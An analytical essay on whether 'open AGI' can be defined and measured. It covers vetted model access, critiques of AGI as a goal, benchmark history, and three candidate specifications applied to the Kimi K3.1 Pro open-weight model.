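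Anthropic and OpenAI have both used vetted access for models with strong cyber abilities, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), reposted by ChinaTechNews, reports that the government had begun choosing who got access, though a White House official said it did not approve private companies' releases. Vetting isn't perfectly secure. Lambert notes that outsiders gained access to Mythos during its most restricted trial. Anthropic could shut them out afterwards, which it couldn't have done if they had downloaded the weights. Vetted release fails the definition because people must be free to use an open system for any purpose without asking permission. This would be true even if every approved user received the weights and all the training data, since those users couldn't pass them on to everyone else.

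Public ownership changes who makes the decision. Tan and colleagues want publicly accountable institutions to build, host and maintain models. One of their examples is BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer. Its weights are available, but its licence forbids certain uses, so it is not open source by the definition, despite its public funding. European countries have also divided their public computing among so many projects that no project had enough for a frontier model. A public institution that did build an AGI would still have to decide whether to publish the weights, and a government might have stronger military reasons than a company to keep them secret.

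## Can "open AGI" be stated precisely enough to pursue and measure?

Even if a developer named a release date and left the weights with a trustee, people might disagree about whether the released model was an AGI. A precise definition would help prevent that dispute. Some researchers would prefer that the developer choose a different goal.

### The case against AGI as a goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI is a bad choice of single goal for the whole field. It describes six traps in setting research goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. People who use the same word think they agree when they don't. Vague terms make for bad science, because an experimenter can interpret almost any result as progress. Researchers treat questions about values as purely technical. Money, fashion or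 luck can determine the goal, and the paper cites definitions based on economic value as an example. Developers rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for, which the paper calls "generality debt". Most of the people who will live with the results have no say in them, partly because few institutions can afford the computing.

Openness doesn't remove the last of these problems. By the time developers publish a model's weights, they have already decided which languages, tasks and risks to take seriously.

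Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and their co-authors want researchers to set more specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. They concede that they can't rule out that AGI would be a good goal if it were better defined. They still reject this argument, because people often like AGI for offering one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the word attracts hype however carefully researchers define it.

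The argument for having many goals applies more to a field than to one organisation. If DeepSeek pursues a well-specified AGI while other groups work on weather forecasting and medical imaging, the field still has many goals. The argument about hype is harder to answer, as Huang's announcement showed.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the goal of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks they can't. The researchers would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills rather than by how many it has. The team includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

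Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers play far better, and he seems good only because other people are worse. In their view, a definition of AGI based on human abilities therefore mislabels a specialized intelligence as general. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

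They also argue that a system with limited resources should concentrate on a few tasks, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem is an argument against a machine that is good at every conceivable problem, because it averages over all of them, including ones with no pattern to learn. It has little bearing on whether one machine can do what people do, since human tasks have a lot in common.

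Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports contrary evidence. Moonshot trained the model with reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task together, and says it improved at all of them. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues count such designs as internally specialised, so they could answer that the model is really a set of specialists. They may be right, but then their advice to specialise doesn't exclude what AGI developers are already building.

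Goldfeder and colleagues say a useful goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable, but SAI isn't clearly more measurable than AGI. "Any task humans can do" is at least as open-ended as the definition in OpenAI's charter, and the paper leaves others to define which further tasks are useful. Comparing how fast systems learn also requires a rule for combining their times on different tasks. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in 1 hour and welding in 100, while another takes 10 hours for each. The second is about five times as fast on the ordinary average, but the two are equal on the geometric mean. Anyone building an open SAI would have to settle much the same details as someone building an open AGI.

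### Vague aims with measurable steps

Researchers have made progress towards goals they couldn't define when they could measure intermediate steps. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces how this became normal in AI. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. Such projects fell far short of their promises, and officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded much of the work, struggled to tell whether researchers were making progress.

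In the late 1980s DARPA adopted the common task framework. Everybody works on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and the organisers score each program on data withheld from entrants. A program that reads handwritten digits is scored on the share it reads correctly, and nobody has to define vision first. Biologists have run a similar contest, CASP, since 1994 for predicting the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind to build AGI, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that did far better in CASP than any earlier method. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) cites the statistician David Donoho's argument that shared tasks are a primary reason for machine learning's success.

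This history supports the critics of AGI almost as much as its defenders. DARPA got results by replacing a grand aim with small ones, and a team with no interest in AGI could have won CASP. But DeepMind's vague ambition did not hurt it at CASP, because the contest was a test the company could have failed.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees with Irving that the vagueness of AGI did little harm until systems came close to it. She would now talk about specific milestones instead, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. A developer that has already promised an open AGI could follow most of her advice and still use the term if it added a specification of what the term means.

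### What a specification needs

The table gives one possible wording for each part of a specification.

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Ability | Does at least as well as the median professional on 90% of 500 new tasks, drawn at random from a published list of occupations |
| System | The model and harness that the public can download, with no calls to outside models |
| Release | Everything the Open Source AI Definition requires, on terms the Open Source Initiative (OSI) approves |
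| Running cost | No more per task than the professional would charge |
| Date | By 31 December 2031 |
| Judge | A body with no stake in the result, which writes the tasks after the developer has fixed the files |

If a specification doesn't name the test and the threshold, the developer can choose them afterwards. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who thought Astra was an AGI and was free to pick the test could claim that open AGI arrived in November 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

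Unless the test defines the system, the developer could pass with a private harness or help from a closed model. Moonshot also sells a faster version of K3.1 Pro, so the model's name doesn't identify which version somebody tested. The judge should record a checksum, a short code computed from the files, which changes if anyone alters them.

Without a list of required files and license terms, the developer could publish only the weights, or forbid some uses, and still call the result open source.

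A cost limit affects a model's ability score. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program can check its answers. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 100. The same model could therefore pass a test on a developer's unlimited budget but fail it on an ordinary user's budget.

Cost also determines who can use the result. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro would need at least 28 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip-hour, running them all year would cost about $490,000. The specification should state how many users share the machine, since the cost per task depends on that number.

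Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how a promise with no date is nearly impossible to check in the present, so it can go on attracting money and attention for years. A promise to match "the best open model" also needs a date because the model it refers to can change. In September, Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reported that the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index came from Xiaomi. By December, the leader was a Moonshot model, on a different Artificial Analysis index.

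Developers who evaluate their own models have an incentive to score them generously. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) attributes a reproducibility crisis in science and engineering to self-reported results. Moonshot's evidence for K3.1 Pro includes an internal benchmark on which the model scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3, but outsiders can't tell much from that. An independent judge also needs limits on its power, because one that could lower the pass mark after seeing the scores would be little better than the developer. Aguilera Briones's audit includes the question of who may revise a threshold.

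### Three versions compared

In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026. The table applies three versions of "open AGI" to it.

| Version | Measurable today? | Met? | Who could act on it? | Does it deserve the name AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open weights within six months of the best closed model on named tests | Yes | Yes, on one broad index | Open developers and their funders | No |
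| 2. Full marks on the ten-ability battery, by a system released whole | Mostly | No | Developers willing to account for their data; public funders | Yes, for mental abilities |
| 3. OpenAI's economic definition, met by downloadable weights | No | Not shown | Governments and employers, who would have to build the test | Yes, on most readings |

### Version 1: within six months of the best closed model

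Taking six months as 183 days, an open model meets this version on day $t$ if

$$\text{best open score on day } t > \text{best closed score on day } t-183.$$

K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on the Progress Index on 3 December, so it passes, and it will keep passing until early March 2027 even if nobody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323, also passed on 3 December but would fail within a week, because Claude Fable 5 reached that level on 9 June. The result could change if the rule required an open model to pass every named test separately, since the lag in computer security has been as long as seven months.

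This version is easy to act on because developers know the target six months ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 on 3 December, so an open model will need to beat that score at the beginning of June 2027. A group of companies could estimate the cost of doing so and decide whether to pay.

But the rule only compares models with one another, so it sets no minimum level of ability. Llama 3.1 405B would have passed when Meta released it in 2024. Two equally poor models, one open and one closed, would also satisfy the rule. Version 1 is a good measure of how well open developers are keeping up, but it would be misleading as a definition of AGI.

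### Version 2: a full score, released whole

A judge could run most of the ten-ability battery now, but would have to choose the questions in advance, or two testers might reach different totals. Checking whether the release is open is harder, because OSI doesn't certify systems and someone would have to decide whether the description of the data was good enough to build an equivalent system. To test this, the judge could ask outside engineers to try to rebuild a small version from the description.

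K3.1 Pro fails on both ability and openness. Its weights don't change between sessions, so with external tools switched off it loses the ten points for storing long-term memories. As for openness, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so publishing the data from the later stage alone wouldn't make up for K3's missing data and training code.

Different organisations have different parts of what this version needs. Moonshot has the more capable model, Ai2 publishes its data and code, and DeepSeek is working on continual learning. A government could pay one of them to do all three.

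Requiring a perfect score is a mistake, because even a very able system can lose points by chance. If it had a 95% chance of full marks on each of the ten abilities, and the results were independent, it would score 100% overall only about 60% of the time. A better rule would require at least nine points out of ten on every ability, with a stated number of attempts. That would still exclude a system with no long-term memory.

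Of the three versions, this one is the strongest candidate for being both AGI and measurable. It requires the full range of a well-educated adult's mental abilities, which is close to what many researchers have meant by AGI. A system could meet this definition and still be unreliable on a project that lasts for months, so people who think AGI means replacing workers would reject it.

### Version 3: most valuable work, from downloadable weights

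Nobody can measure this version yet, because OpenAI has never specified the jobs, comparison group or cost limit that its definition requires. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no laboratory test could measure it, because the definition describes the state of the world and testing a system in isolation is a category error. For example, whether an AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients.

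That is convincing for jobs where permission is the main obstacle. In many others, employers could randomly assign real orders to the model or a person and have clients judge the results without knowing which was which. This would be a form of Nilsson's employment test. *Unsocial Intelligence* quotes his idea of measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Suppose a statistics agency drew jobs at random in proportion to the wages people earned from them in 2018, and organised a trial for each. If the model won 55% of 200 trials, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so the true share could be below half. With the same share of wins in 1,000 trials, the margin would be about three points, and the agency could conclude that the model was better at most of the work. Such a test is logically possible, but it would be slow, and the main obstacle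 is its cost.

The agency would also have to state whether physical work counts and whether the people in the trial may download and use the model themselves.

There is no good evidence that K3.1 Pro meets this version. Its predecessor lost to Claude Fable 5 on professional work. Moonshot has since trained it further on financial research and long-running tasks, but better scores on those would still leave most of the economy's work untested. Until somebody builds the test, a developer that adopts this version can't tell which kind of work to improve next. If a downloadable model passed, few people would object to calling it AGI.

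### Is anything both AGI and measurable?

One could object that none of the three versions is both measurable and AGI. This is true of version 1 and, for now, version 3. Version 2 is a partial exception, and anyone who defends the objection has to explain what is wrong with that version.

One objection is that any fixed test stops working once developers aim at it. AI Snake Oil says that definitions based on benchmarks encourage systems that beat the test without being useful. Developers did adapt to the ARC puzzles in this way. But this is easier to guard against with open models than with closed ones. Published weights don't change, so a judge can write new questions after the release that can't have been in the training data. A company that runs a closed model can replace it between tests. New questions meet one of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for trusting a score, that the test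 items be independent of the model. The items must also be a random sample from the relevant range, and numerous enough.

Even a perfect score on new questions proves only that the model does well on questions of that kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any broader conclusion needs further assumptions, which testers should state and check. For example, inferring that a system would remember a client after a year because it remembers a story after two days requires an assumption about forgetting. Testers can test its memory after a week and then after a month, and limit their conclusion to what they find. Schools and employers reason similarly about people when they rely on exams and trial periods.

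The objection is correct that measurement gets harder as a specification comes closer to everything people mean by AGI. A judge can run a mathematics test in a day. A memory test takes days or weeks, and a test of managing a building project takes months even if the model is fast, because it has to wait for deliveries and replies from the client. But these are differences of degree, and a specification can be demanding enough to deserve the name AGI and still be possible to check before 2031.

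AI Snake Oil also doubts that the result would matter, arguing that nobody can act on a declaration of AGI because the economic effects depend on decades of adoption. That may be true for most businesses. But if a developer had promised to release its AGI, and a sealed copy passed an independent judge's test, the developer would have to publish the files by the agreed date or break its promise.
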